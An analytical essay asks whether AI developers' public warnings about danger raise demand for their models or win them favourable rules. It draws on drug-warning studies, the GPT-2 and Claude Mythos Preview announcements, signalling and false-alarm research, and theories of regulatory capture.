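On 22 September 2025 President Donald Trump gave a warning based on much weaker evidence. At a White House briefing with the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., Trump told pregnant women to avoid acetaminophen, the painkiller in Tylenol, also called paracetamol. He blamed the drug for much of the rise in autism and suggested that communities without it had "no autism," MPR News (2025) reported. The FDA's written announcement afterwards substantially corrected these claims, according to CIDRAP's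 *White House autism announcement triggers surge in online searches for leucovorin, Tylenol*.

Trump had cited a review of 46 studies. *Paracetamol in Pregnancy* alleges selective reporting in that review and notes that it used only observational studies. Women who take a painkiller during pregnancy often have a fever or an infection, which could itself affect the child. Comparing siblings removes some of the differences between children who were exposed to the drug and those who weren't, because siblings share a mother and many of their genes. Cunningham (2026), in *Acetaminophen in pregnancy shows no link to autism or ADHD, again*, describes the latest such comparison, which found no link. Dolan (2026), in *The stronger the evidence, the weaker the link*, describes a review in which the apparent risk shrank once the reviewers set aside the weaker studies.

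Doctors and scientists disputed the claim at once, but emergency departments still ordered less acetaminophen for pregnant patients after the White House autism briefing. Jeremy Faust and Michael Barnett studied 88,857 emergency department visits by pregnant patients and 853,216 by other patients, according to HealthDay. They used earlier trends to predict weekly acetaminophen orders and compared the predictions with actual orders. Between the briefing and 7 December, orders for pregnant patients were about 10% below the prediction. They were 16% below it in the first month and 20% below it in the third week, according to Brown University's *White House autism briefing linked to swift shifts in prescribing patterns* (2026).

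Orders for comparable non-pregnant women did not change, so a shortage or a general move to other painkillers can't explain the drop. Researchers had published no new trials, and medical bodies had not changed their guidelines. Faust and Barnett say their design can't prove the briefing caused the drop, but the study is still unusually good evidence that a warning changed what people did.

The effect may not have lasted. Orders seemed to be returning to normal by early December, but epocrates says part of the rebound may be due to the usual late-autumn rise in acetaminophen use, which the model didn't account for. NPR's Sydney Lupkin reports that Tylenol's maker, Kenvue, also said consumption had improved in December. The hospital records cannot show how many women stopped taking Tylenol at home, or whether orders fell because patients refused the drug or because doctors stopped offering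 it.

At the same briefing, officials promoted another drug, leucovorin, as a possible treatment for autism. Prescriptions for children aged 5 to 17 rose to 71% above the expected level, and more than doubled in the second week. The endorsement produced a much larger percentage change than the warning did. This must be partly because few children had been taking leucovorin, while acetaminophen is the standard painkiller in pregnancy and has few substitutes.

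### Who believed the president

Several teams surveyed Americans about the claim over the next four months. The health research organisation KFF (2025) began interviewing the day after the briefing. The survey in *Party identification and public attitudes toward raw milk, water fluoridation, and acetaminophen* (Viskupič, Wiltse and colleagues, 2026) began two days later. *Endorsement of Increased-Risk Claims About Tylenol and Autism* (Downs, Otten and Anglin, 2026) tested different wordings in October. Perlis, Santillana and colleagues ran the largest survey that winter for *Knowledge and Misinformation Regarding Autism Risk Factors* (2026).

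| Survey | When | Adults | Said the claim was true | Offered "not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KFF | 23–29 September 2025 | 1,334 | 34% | No |
| Viskupič and colleagues | 25 September – 14 October 2025 | 2,135 | 21% | Yes |
| Downs and colleagues | 24–27 October 2025 | 1,957 | 21% | No |
| Perlis and colleagues | 18 December 2025 – 27 January 2026 | 30,288 | 23% | Yes |

The surveys in this table differ too much to show that belief faded after September. Two of the later ones let people say they weren't sure, and the other sampled about twice as many Democrats as Republicans. Few people were certain the claim was true in any case, with only 4% telling KFF that it definitely was.

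Belief differed sharply by party. In KFF's poll, 56% of Republicans thought the claim was definitely or probably true, while 59% of Democrats called it definitely false. Perlis and colleagues found that the odds of believing it were about 4.5 times as high among people who trusted Trump a lot as among those who didn't trust him at all. People with a lot of trust in scientists had about half the odds of those with none. Hospital records don't list patients' politics, so nobody can tell from them whether Republican women were the ones who went without the drug.

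The wording of the question also mattered. Downs and colleagues randomly asked some people whether Tylenol in pregnancy "increases" the risk of autism and others whether it "causes" autism. Among people with a college degree, 21% agreed that it increases the risk and 13% that it causes autism. Among people without a degree, about 24% agreed with each version. Some college graduates evidently accept that something raises a risk without believing that it causes the harm. Pollsters who ask whether AI "increases the risk" of extinction could likewise get agreement from people who don't believe AI would cause it.

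Viskupič and colleagues found that only 21% of their participants believed the drug caused autism, but 41% wanted the government to issue guidelines against taking it during pregnancy. Many people seem willing to support a precaution against a danger they doubt. If they treat AI the same way, warnings could raise support for restrictions without persuading most of the public that the danger is real, and a poll about belief would underestimate that effect.

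KFF's poll is weaker evidence about the distrust claim. Half of adults trusted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on vaccines, down from 63% two years earlier. Trust fell from 88% to 64% among Democrats and stayed at about 40% among Republicans. But the question was about vaccines, and the government had been changing vaccine policy for months, so the poll can't show how the Tylenol warning itself affected trust.

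### Why a longer list of side effects can sound safer

Only the United States and New Zealand let companies advertise prescription drugs directly to the public. FDA rules from the late 1990s require American adverts to balance a drug's benefits with its risks, so a typical television commercial ends with a long list of side effects, from stroke to dry mouth. Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements*, tested whether the minor side effects make the serious ones seem less alarming.

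They expected this because people often judge a set of facts by averaging them instead of adding them up. If *s* is how bad each side effect seems and *w* is how much weight a person gives it, then

overall severity = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Suppose a drug has four serious side effects that each rate 6 out of 7, so the average is 6. Adding two minor ones that rate 2 lowers the average to 4.7, although the drug is now slightly worse. If a reader gives each serious effect three times the weight of a minor one, the average is 5.4. These numbers are illustrative, and the real differences were smaller.

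In each experiment, some people got the full list of side effects and others got only the serious ones. Everyone then rated how severe the side effects were on a seven-point scale. The last column gives the effect size, *d*.

| Drug and format | People | Full list | Serious only | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cymbalta, radio-style advert | 804 | 5.43 | 5.62 | 0.17 |
| Lunesta, print advert | 400 | 4.09 | 4.41 | 0.25 |
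| Abilify, one-page fact box | 399 | 5.33 | 5.74 | 0.37 |
| Concerta, advert text | 452 | 5.13 | 5.47 | 0.30 |
| Xylopinol, an invented drug | 400 | 5.52 | 5.85 | 0.33 |

The full version of the Cymbalta advert was three seconds longer than the other version because the announcer also mentioned nausea, dry mouth and constipation. People who heard the full version remembered more of the serious side effects but still judged them less severe overall, so they can't simply have stopped listening. For Xylopinol, another 204 people saw the full list with the serious effects in large red type. Their average rating was 5.84, almost the same as for people who saw only the serious effects. This fits the averaging explanation, because the red type should lead readers to give those effects more weight.

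Pooling these experiments with one more gave a small but consistent effect of 0.285 across 2,855 people, with a margin of error from 0.20 to 0.37. The evidence that dilution helps sell drugs is weaker. In three of the five experiments, Sivanathan and Kakkar found that the full list did not directly make the drug more attractive. In all five, they found an indirect effect, in which the full list lowered severity ratings and people who gave lower ratings liked the drug more. However, people who already liked a drug may have rated its side effects as less severe, and nobody in these experiments could buy anything.

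If dilution applies to AI warnings, a developer that mentions extinction alongside wrong answers and clumsy refusals may worry readers less than one that mentions extinction alone. But extinction is so much worse than the other items that readers might not average them together. A developer could test this at little expense by showing readers two versions of the same system card.

### Sales that rise after a delay

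A seller who admits a flaw can seem more honest, and customers may then believe the rest of the advert. Marketing researchers describe a message that gives both good and bad points as two-sided. Steinhart, Carmon and Trope (2013), in *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time*, proposed that a warning both worries people about the product and raises their trust in the advert. They predicted that the worry would have more influence at first but that the trust would outweigh it later.

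Steinhart and colleagues reasoned from construal-level theory, which holds that people think about distant things in terms of their gist and about near things in terms of details. They classed a side effect as a detail and an advert's honesty as part of its gist, so they expected the side effect to matter less and the honesty more with distance in time. They tested this in Israel in four experiments, three of which compared adverts with and without a warning.

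| Product and measure | People | Soon, no warning | Soon, warning | Later, no warning | Later, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes, packs ordered | 71 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 5.16 |
| Sweetener, packages ordered | 74 | 5.50 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 2.92 |
| Hair-loss drug, appeal from 1 to 7 | 76 | 4.29 | 3.17 | 3.35 | 4.94 |

In the first experiment, smokers saw an advert for a cigarette brand they didn't know, and half of the adverts included a warning about the risks of smoking. The smokers could then order packs at $2 each. Some expected delivery within 24 hours and others in three months. The warning reduced orders in the 24-hour group but raised them about sixfold in the three-month group. The researchers didn't deliver any cigarettes.

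In the second experiment, women who used artificial sweeteners saw an advert for some and decided how much to order, either at once or two weeks later. A warning in the advert nearly eliminated immediate orders, but after two weeks the women who had seen the warning ordered more than three times as much as those who hadn't.

The third experiment involved 34 men and an advert for an erectile-dysfunction drug with a warning about side effects such as heart disease. Those who thought the drug would go on sale the following year found it more attractive than those who expected it soon (4.67 against 3.74). They also trusted the advert more and worried less about side effects. But every man saw the warning, so the experiment can't show that the warning caused these differences. A drug that is a year away might seem more attractive even without a warning.

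The hair-loss experiment, the last of the four, tested trust more directly. Immediately after seeing the advert, men rated it about equally trustworthy with a warning of weight gain (3.56) and without one (3.65). Two weeks later, the ratings were 4.88 with the warning and 3.35 without. In a related study, 100 women were asked what they remembered of the sweetener advert. Of those asked soon after seeing it, about 21% gave a general answer, such as that they had seen a warning, instead of naming a particular symptom. Of those asked days later, 63% did. This helps explain how people could still see an advert as honest when the danger it described had become less vivid to them.

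The direction and size of the effect are both surprising. Steinhart and colleagues showed the cigarette advert to 23 marketing professors, who generally expected opinions of the product to get worse with time. Surprising results need large samples, but the four experiments had only 255 participants between them, with about 17 to 20 in each group. Smokers who saw the warning and expected later delivery ordered 5.16 packs on average, with a standard deviation of 7.38, so a few of them must have ordered a great many. In a group of 17, one smoker who orders 20 packs adds more than a pack to the average.

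The reversal between "soon" and "later" was clearly significant in all three experiments with a comparison group, but several of the separate comparisons only just reached the usual threshold for significance, and the one for immediate cigarette orders narrowly missed it. The later experiments replicate the first only loosely, because each changed the product, the kind of delay or the measure. The same team also ran all four, so a larger test by other researchers would be stronger evidence than these four together.

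Steinhart and colleagues' effect depends on people seeing the warning once and deciding later. Picture warnings on cigarette packs led more smokers to try to quit, but this does not contradict the results, because smokers see the warning every time they take out a cigarette, so it has no time to fade.

### Would it work for a warning of catastrophe?

These experiments are the closest laboratory support for the demand claim, and some features of the AI market fit them. For example, a manager may read about a new model in spring and sign a contract in autumn. By then they might remember only that the company was frank about the risks, which is an attractive quality in a supplier.

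However, the theory also gives a reason to doubt this, because the effect depends on the harm being a detail. Before each experiment, Steinhart and colleagues had 25 people rate what mattered most in judging the product, and every time the honesty of the advert was rated as more important than the side effects. Few people would treat human extinction as a detail when judging a chatbot. If it is the main point of the message, construal-level theory predicts that distance will make people think about the danger more, so sales should fall both immediately and later.

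Much of what developers disclose is less dramatic than a warning about extinction. A notice that a chatbot makes mistakes, or a system card reporting that a model sometimes invents sources, is much more like a warning about weight gain. If the delayed effect is real, these disclosures should help to sell AI, even if talk of extinction does nothing for sales or reduces them.

Developers' warnings are also voluntary, which ought to make people trust them more. Steinhart and colleagues tried to test this in pilot studies but couldn't, because most participants didn't believe that a company would include a warning voluntarily. Some people who hear an AI executive talk about extinction similarly suspect that the company must be gaining something from it. For them the warning would not create the trust that is supposed to increase sales.

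Critics such as Michael Serazio usually have a different mechanism in mind, in which the danger makes the product seem powerful. Steinhart and colleagues didn't measure whether a warning made a drug seem stronger. Sivanathan and Kakkar came closer by asking people how likely a fully effective drug was to have serious side effects, but they didn't test whether a frightening side effect makes a drug seem more powerful. They asked the question to check that such beliefs weren't distorting their results, and the dilution effect mostly held up when they allowed for those beliefs.

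An experiment could separate the two mechanisms. Researchers could show people an advert for an AI product with no warning, a warning about ordinary mistakes, or a warning that AI could cause extinction. They would offer some people a subscription immediately and others two weeks later, and ask everyone how honest the company seemed and how capable the product seemed. If warnings raise sales by making the company seem honest, both warnings should raise trust, and the warning about mistakes should raise later sales at least as much as the extinction warning. If Serazio is right, only the extinction warning should make the product seem more capable, and people who saw it should buy more even when offered the subscription immediately, before they have had time to forget the warning.

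## AI models described as too dangerous to release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but said it would not release the full version to the public because people might misuse it. Anthropic did much the same in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at breaking into software. Both developers promoted a product and warned about it in the same announcement, as drug adverts do. Because the warnings concerned particular models, outsiders could check them by testing those models, whereas nobody can test a forecast of extinction. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark put their names to the GPT-2 announcement and later helped to found Anthropic.

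### GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the model could write reasonable passages on familiar subjects, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, about half the time. OpenAI published a research paper and a small version of the model but withheld the full version, the training data and the training code because it worried that people would use the model to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. This was a danger warning only in a loose sense, since fake news and spam are not catastrophic.

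OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it might be wrong. It knew other researchers could build a similar model, but hoped to gain time for discussion. It then released larger versions in May and August, and let selected research groups study the full model before releasing it in November.

The announcement made OpenAI much better known. That August, MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought withholding the model was a smart precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision on the grounds that fake media was easier to make than ever and that people relied more than ever on social media for the truth.

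Some of the research supported OpenAI's concern. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* describes a Cornell study in which a person first picked out the best GPT-2 articles. 72% of one group found these articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it conceded that it could not know about every threat. Few people had had access to the full model before then, so the half-size version released in August provides better evidence. People rated its writing almost as credible (6.72 out of 10, against 6.91 for the full model), yet it had caused no visible harm in three months of public availability. More than five other groups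 had also replicated GPT-2 by then. The danger from GPT-2 was probably small, though OpenAI was right that machines would soon make fake text easy to produce.

GPT-2 is weak evidence about how warnings affect demand, because OpenAI gave the model away and had no similar product to sell. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, but there is no particular reason to think the warning about GPT-2 led to the investment.

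### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Mythos Preview could beat all but the most skilled humans at finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws an attacker could use, and at writing exploits, the programs that use them. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, and warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

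Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Participants were to find and fix software flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens.

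Unlike most warnings about AI, this warning came from a company that also supplied a remedy, which was to scan software and repair it. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that Altman, whose company competes with Anthropic, called the launch "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to telling people that you have built a bomb and will sell them a shelter for $100 million. Anthropic was giving away $100 million, at least at first, rather than charging it. But the comparison does show why a frightened company might become a paying customer, much as fear of crime leads people to buy guns.

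Other critics did not sell competing products. In a BBC article titled "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them", the linguist Emily Bender described a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab. An article published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute compared such warnings to a 1970s sales tactic called "fear, uncertainty and doubt". The comparison is imperfect because the phrase originally referred to IBM salespeople who made customers nervous about other companies' computers, not their own.

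Security specialists were divided. Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, thought the risks were credible and that giving trusted teams a head start was a reasonable trade-off, even though he could not use the model himself. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* emphasized that the danger had come from general improvements in the model rather than special training in hacking. If so, any developer making similar improvements could end up with a similarly dangerous model.

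### What the tests of Mythos showed

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview soon after the announcement. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

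The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the institute tested a newer version a month later, and that it took over the same network in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed a simulation of industrial systems, which the earlier version had failed to complete, in three of ten attempts.

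Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found different answers for the two skills. On a combined index of about fifteen tests, mostly of writing exploits, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range three to thirteen months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Claims that the two models were equal relied on an early version of Mythos Preview or on tests where both models scored close to the maximum.

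The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic was paying for a very large search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked thoroughly, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four false positives. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools.

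Schneier's objection therefore has some support, but it concerns the weaker half of Anthropic's case. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. The independent tests largely support Anthropic's claim about this ability.

Fixing the flaws has been slower than finding them. Anthropic reported that by late May the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software. Anthropic had separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, which are often maintained by volunteers. Outside firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos Preview had rated serious, and confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, but they had fixed only 75, and some asked it to slow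 down. Schneier found the low number of fixes suspicious and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic says that publishing a flaw before it is fixed would help attackers. Withholding details until then is standard practice in computer security, but it also means that outsiders had to take much of the total on trust.

Anthropic held back this level of ability for only about two months. On 2 June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. By 12 June customers were using Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the Fable models offer Mythos-level ability with safeguards that block or limit risky uses. Either the last work on the safeguards went quickly or the statement of 2 June was too pessimistic. A sceptic could reasonably say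 that such a short delay on grounds of danger also helps to promote the product. However, the versions with fewer safeguards were still restricted to vetted organisations that autumn.

### How a warning can advertise a model

Critics who call warnings criti-hype believe that they make a product seem powerful. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows when this would work. Let *p* be the buyer's initial belief that a model is powerful. Let *a* be the chance that the maker of a powerful model warns about it, and *b* the chance that the maker of a weak model does so. After hearing a warning, the buyer's belief should be

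P(powerful | warning) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Suppose that 20 of every 100 new models are powerful, and that developers warn about 60% of the powerful ones and 10% of the weak ones. The buyer will hear 12 warnings about powerful models and 8 about weak ones, so a warning raises the buyer's estimate of the chance that a model is powerful from 20% to 60% (12 in 20). The other rows change only how often developers warn. All the numbers are illustrative.

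| Makers of powerful models who warn | Makers of weak models who warn | Belief before | Belief after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| 60% | 50% | 20% | 23% |
| 100% | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 60% | 20% | 11% |

A warning is good evidence that a model is powerful only if makers of powerful models give it more often than makers of weak ones. Once makers of weak models copy it, the warning loses most of its value as evidence, and if every developer warns about every model, it has none. If makers of weak models warn more often, perhaps because they have little else to advertise, buyers should treat a warning as evidence that the model is weak.

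Withholding a model loses the developer sales, but in economists' usual account of signalling, that loss does not by itself make withholding more convincing than talk. A signal works in that account when those who have the quality being signalled give up less to send it than those who lack it. Withholding fails this condition because the maker of a weak model gives up very little, since few people would have bought it, while the maker of a strong model gives up more.

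The risk that somebody will check keeps makers of weak models from copying the warning. Anthropic let dozens of organisations and a government institute try Mythos Preview, and a weak model would have embarrassed the company within days. But a warning changes buyers' beliefs less once they can see test results. Suppose that 90% of powerful models and 5% of weak ones pass an independent test. Passing would raise a buyer's belief that the model is powerful from 20% to 82%. A warning with the rates in the table's top row would then raise it to 96%, a gain of 14 points instead of the 40 it would add without the test. Warnings should therefore be most effective as advertising among people who never see the tests, a group that probably includes most of the public and many investors.

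A warning that a model is dangerous can raise demand by convincing buyers that the model is powerful, but it can also lower demand by making them expect trouble from using it. If a buyer would pay $100 for a powerful model and $20 for a weak one, raising their belief that the model is powerful from 20% to 60% raises what they would pay from $36 to $68. The warning would still reduce demand if it also made the buyer expect more than $32 worth of trouble from using the model. With Mythos, much of the trouble would come from attackers with similar models, and a company could not escape it by declining to buy. The Mythos warning is therefore better suited to selling than a warning about a product that mainly endangers its own users.

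### Demand after April 2026

Anthropic was already growing very quickly before the announcement, and it continued to do so afterwards. It often reports its run-rate revenue, which is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve (Willison, 2026). The figures up to March come from VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it hit a $30 billion revenue run rate* (2026). Anthropic (2026) reported the April figure the day before the Mythos warning, and Anthropic (2026) gave the May figure in a funding announcement.

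| Date | Run-rate revenue | Growth since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | — |
| February 2026 | $14 billion | +56% |
| March 2026 | $19 billion | +36% |
| 6 April 2026, the day before the warning | $30 billion | +58% |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | +57% |

Revenue grew by about the same percentage after the warning as just before it. The intervals differ in length, which could hide a modest effect, but there is no sign of a sudden jump. The number of large customers was also rising before the warning. On 6 April more than 1,000 businesses were spending at least $1 million a year with Anthropic, twice as many as at the end of February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic taps Google and Broadcom for yet more AI chips* (2026).

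The warning's effect on investors is less clear. They valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February. A week after the warning, The Next Web's *Anthropic attracts $800 billion valuation offers* (2026) reported offers at about $800 billion, and in late May Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. The February valuation and the April offers were both about 27 times run-rate revenue, and the May valuation was about 21 times. By this crude measure, investors paid no more for each dollar of revenue after the warning than before it, which weakens the argument that they rewarded Anthropic for frightening people. However, the multiple often falls as a company gets bigger, so the warning could have kept it somewhat higher than it would otherwise have been.

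There was clearly demand for Mythos itself. Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations* reports that in June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, and that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access. Anthropic had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive capabilities with US officials. Government interest could also hurt sales. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers on 12 June, after a US export control directive required it to cut off foreign nationals. The government later lifted the controls.

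None of this isolates the effect of the warning. Customers learned on the same day that Mythos Preview was dangerous and that it was extremely good at working with code, and for a security team these are nearly the same fact. Even minute-by-minute changes in the share prices of cybersecurity companies would combine reactions to both. Some partners had been using the model for weeks before the announcement, so they didn't need the warning to know it was powerful. Fortune's *Anthropic raises $65 billion at record $965 billion valuation* (2026) also lists reasons for the growth besides Mythos, including a surge of consumer users and the popularity of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A fair comparison would need two similar models with the same test results, only one of them launched with a warning.

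### Whether GPT-2 was a false alarm

If people remember GPT-2 as a false alarm, they may take later warnings less seriously. Brian Phillips made this connection in The Ringer, presumably with GPT-2 in mind, when he wrote that "too dangerous to release" was a move the industry had "pulled before" (reported in Naureckas, 2026, *The AI Mythos*).

Most research on false alarms concerns the weather, and its results conflict. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that an increase of one standard deviation in an area's share of false alarms went with 12% to 29% more deaths. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that the share of false alarms in a person's county did not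 predict whether they said they would take shelter. People generally thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. The results may differ partly because one study counted deaths and the other asked people what they would do. Areas with many false alarms may also be more dangerous for other reasons.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment in which people decided whether to salt a town's roads after receiving advice that was sometimes wrong. A very high rate of false alarms led to worse decisions, but reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference. Telling people the probability of freezing made them more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions.

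These studies are about repeated false alarms from one source about one familiar danger. The GPT-2 warning was a single case, made seven years earlier by a different company about a different danger, so we expect it did little to reduce trust in the Mythos warning. The decision by Apple, Google and Microsoft to join the project in April 2026 fits this, though they could judge the model by using it, whatever they remembered about 2019. Members of the public couldn't use the model, so any loss of trust is more likely among them. A survey could detect that loss only by comparing people who remember GPT-2 with otherwise similar people who don't.

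The accuracy of AI warnings is also harder to judge than that of weather warnings. Withholding a model can prevent the harm its developer warned about, whereas a forecast doesn't affect whether a tornado hits. If Glasswing's partners repair enough software, the attacks Anthropic feared may never happen, and people may remember the warning about Mythos as another exaggeration.

Warnings also lose their qualifications as people repeat them. In its GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI described its cautious approach to publishing as a trial and said it wasn't sure it had made the right decision. It didn't call the model "too dangerous to release" in that announcement.

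## Whether warnings won developers favourable rules, 2023 to August 2026

From 2023 to August 2026, lawmakers in Europe and the United States argued over rules for the most capable AI models. Developers took public positions on most of these proposals, so comparing what they asked for with what they got can test the capture claim. Since the 1970s, economists have also studied how regulation can make a company richer.

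### How a rule can help the companies it binds

The best-known account is George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which he argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly serves it. An industry can ask the state for money, limits on new rivals, measures against substitute products, or help in fixing prices. Stigler thought limits on new rivals were usually worth more than money, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

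Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railroads. States allowed heavier trucks where the average rail journey was longer and trucks therefore threatened the railroads less. They also did so where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were good. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000 pounds of cargo if they served two or more railroad stations, but to 14,000 pounds if they served only one. A truck does the same damage to a road however many stations it serves, so this rule must have been about competition.

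A rule can favour large companies and still be worth having. Conversable Economist (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's milder version of Stigler's theory, with drug approval as an example. Requiring proof that a medicine is safe and effective protects patients, but a large drug company can afford to provide that proof more easily than a small one. So a developer that would profit from a safety law may still be right that the public needs it.

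Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained how a company can gain from a rule that it also has to obey. If a rule makes each unit more expensive for smaller rivals to produce, they sell less and the market price goes up. The dominant company gains, even if it sells no more than before, when

rise in the market price > rise in its own average cost

The price rises less if customers can easily do without the product. Salop and Scheffman note that a compulsory product standard may shut out rivals while costing the dominant company almost nothing.

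Much of the cost of complying with an AI safety law is fixed, because a developer has to write the same reports whether it has a thousand customers or a million. *Raising rivals' fixed costs* (2015) shows that in many economic models a well-placed company can gain from higher fixed costs, even if its own rise as much as its rivals', because some rivals leave the market.

Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, explained in 1983 how laws that protect a company from competition get passed, though voters would presumably reject them if that aim were open. His example in *Bootleggers and Baptists* is the law that closes bars on Sundays. Baptists sincerely campaign for it on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, benefit because their legal competitors are shut, and the two groups never need to meet.

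The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this theory to AI in June 2023. He cast safety campaigners as the Baptists and chief executives who wanted protection from competition as the bootleggers. But a developer that sincerely fears AI and would also profit from regulation fits both roles.

### A fixed cost for a large and a small developer

Suppose, for illustration, that complying with a safety law costs any developer $20 million a year. A large developer has revenue of $10 billion and a small one has $100 million, and each keeps 15% as profit. If the small developer closes, half of its customers move to the large one, and half of the revenue they bring is profit.

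| Annual profit, in millions of dollars | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| No law | 1,500 | 15 |
| The law covers everyone | 1,480 | −5 |
| The law covers everyone and the small developer closes | 1,505 | 0 |
| The law covers only revenue above $500 million | 1,480 | 15 |

The cost is 0.2% of the large developer's revenue but 20% of the small one's. Once the small developer closes, the large one is $5 million better off than it was without the law. If ten such rivals closed, it would be $230 million better off.

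A size threshold reverses this result. The large developer still pays $20 million but gains no customers, so it would oppose the law if it cared only about profit.

Even with the threshold, the law would burden some of the developers it covers more than others. A developer with revenue of $600 million would lose 22% of its profit, while the large developer, with the same profit margin, would lose 1.3%. If the large developer was already spending $18 million a year on the same tests and reports, the law would cost it only another $2 million. It could then support the law at little expense, and might gain if a careless competitor had to delay its releases.

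### What the capture claim predicts

If warnings are a way for developers to win protective rules, we would expect developers who warn to support binding laws that burden their rivals more than themselves. We would also expect legislatures to pass those laws, and to do so because of the warnings, since a law that would have passed anyway is not evidence that the warnings had an effect.

Companies can also capture regulation by keeping it weak or voluntary, or by preventing it altogether. The tobacco industry did this in 1965, when Congress replaced a strong warning label with a mild one. Danger warnings seem badly suited to this kind of capture, because telling legislators that a product might kill everyone gives them a reason to regulate it.

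### Altman's licensing proposal and the extinction statement

The best evidence for capture by heavy rules comes from May 2023. On 16 May Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that government intervention would be "critical" as models became more powerful. He proposed licensing and testing before release, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the licences, or a registration scheme, would apply to models above a certain level of sophistication. Senators from both parties supported a new federal agency for AI, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

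A licence limits entry to a market, which Stigler thought industries wanted most, and OpenAI was then the best-known company in its market. It also already did some of what Altman proposed. Altman wrote in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it, with help from outside experts. Compulsory testing would therefore have cost OpenAI less than a competitor that did none. But Altman told the senators that he did not want to slow down small companies or open-source projects, and his threshold would have exempted many of them.

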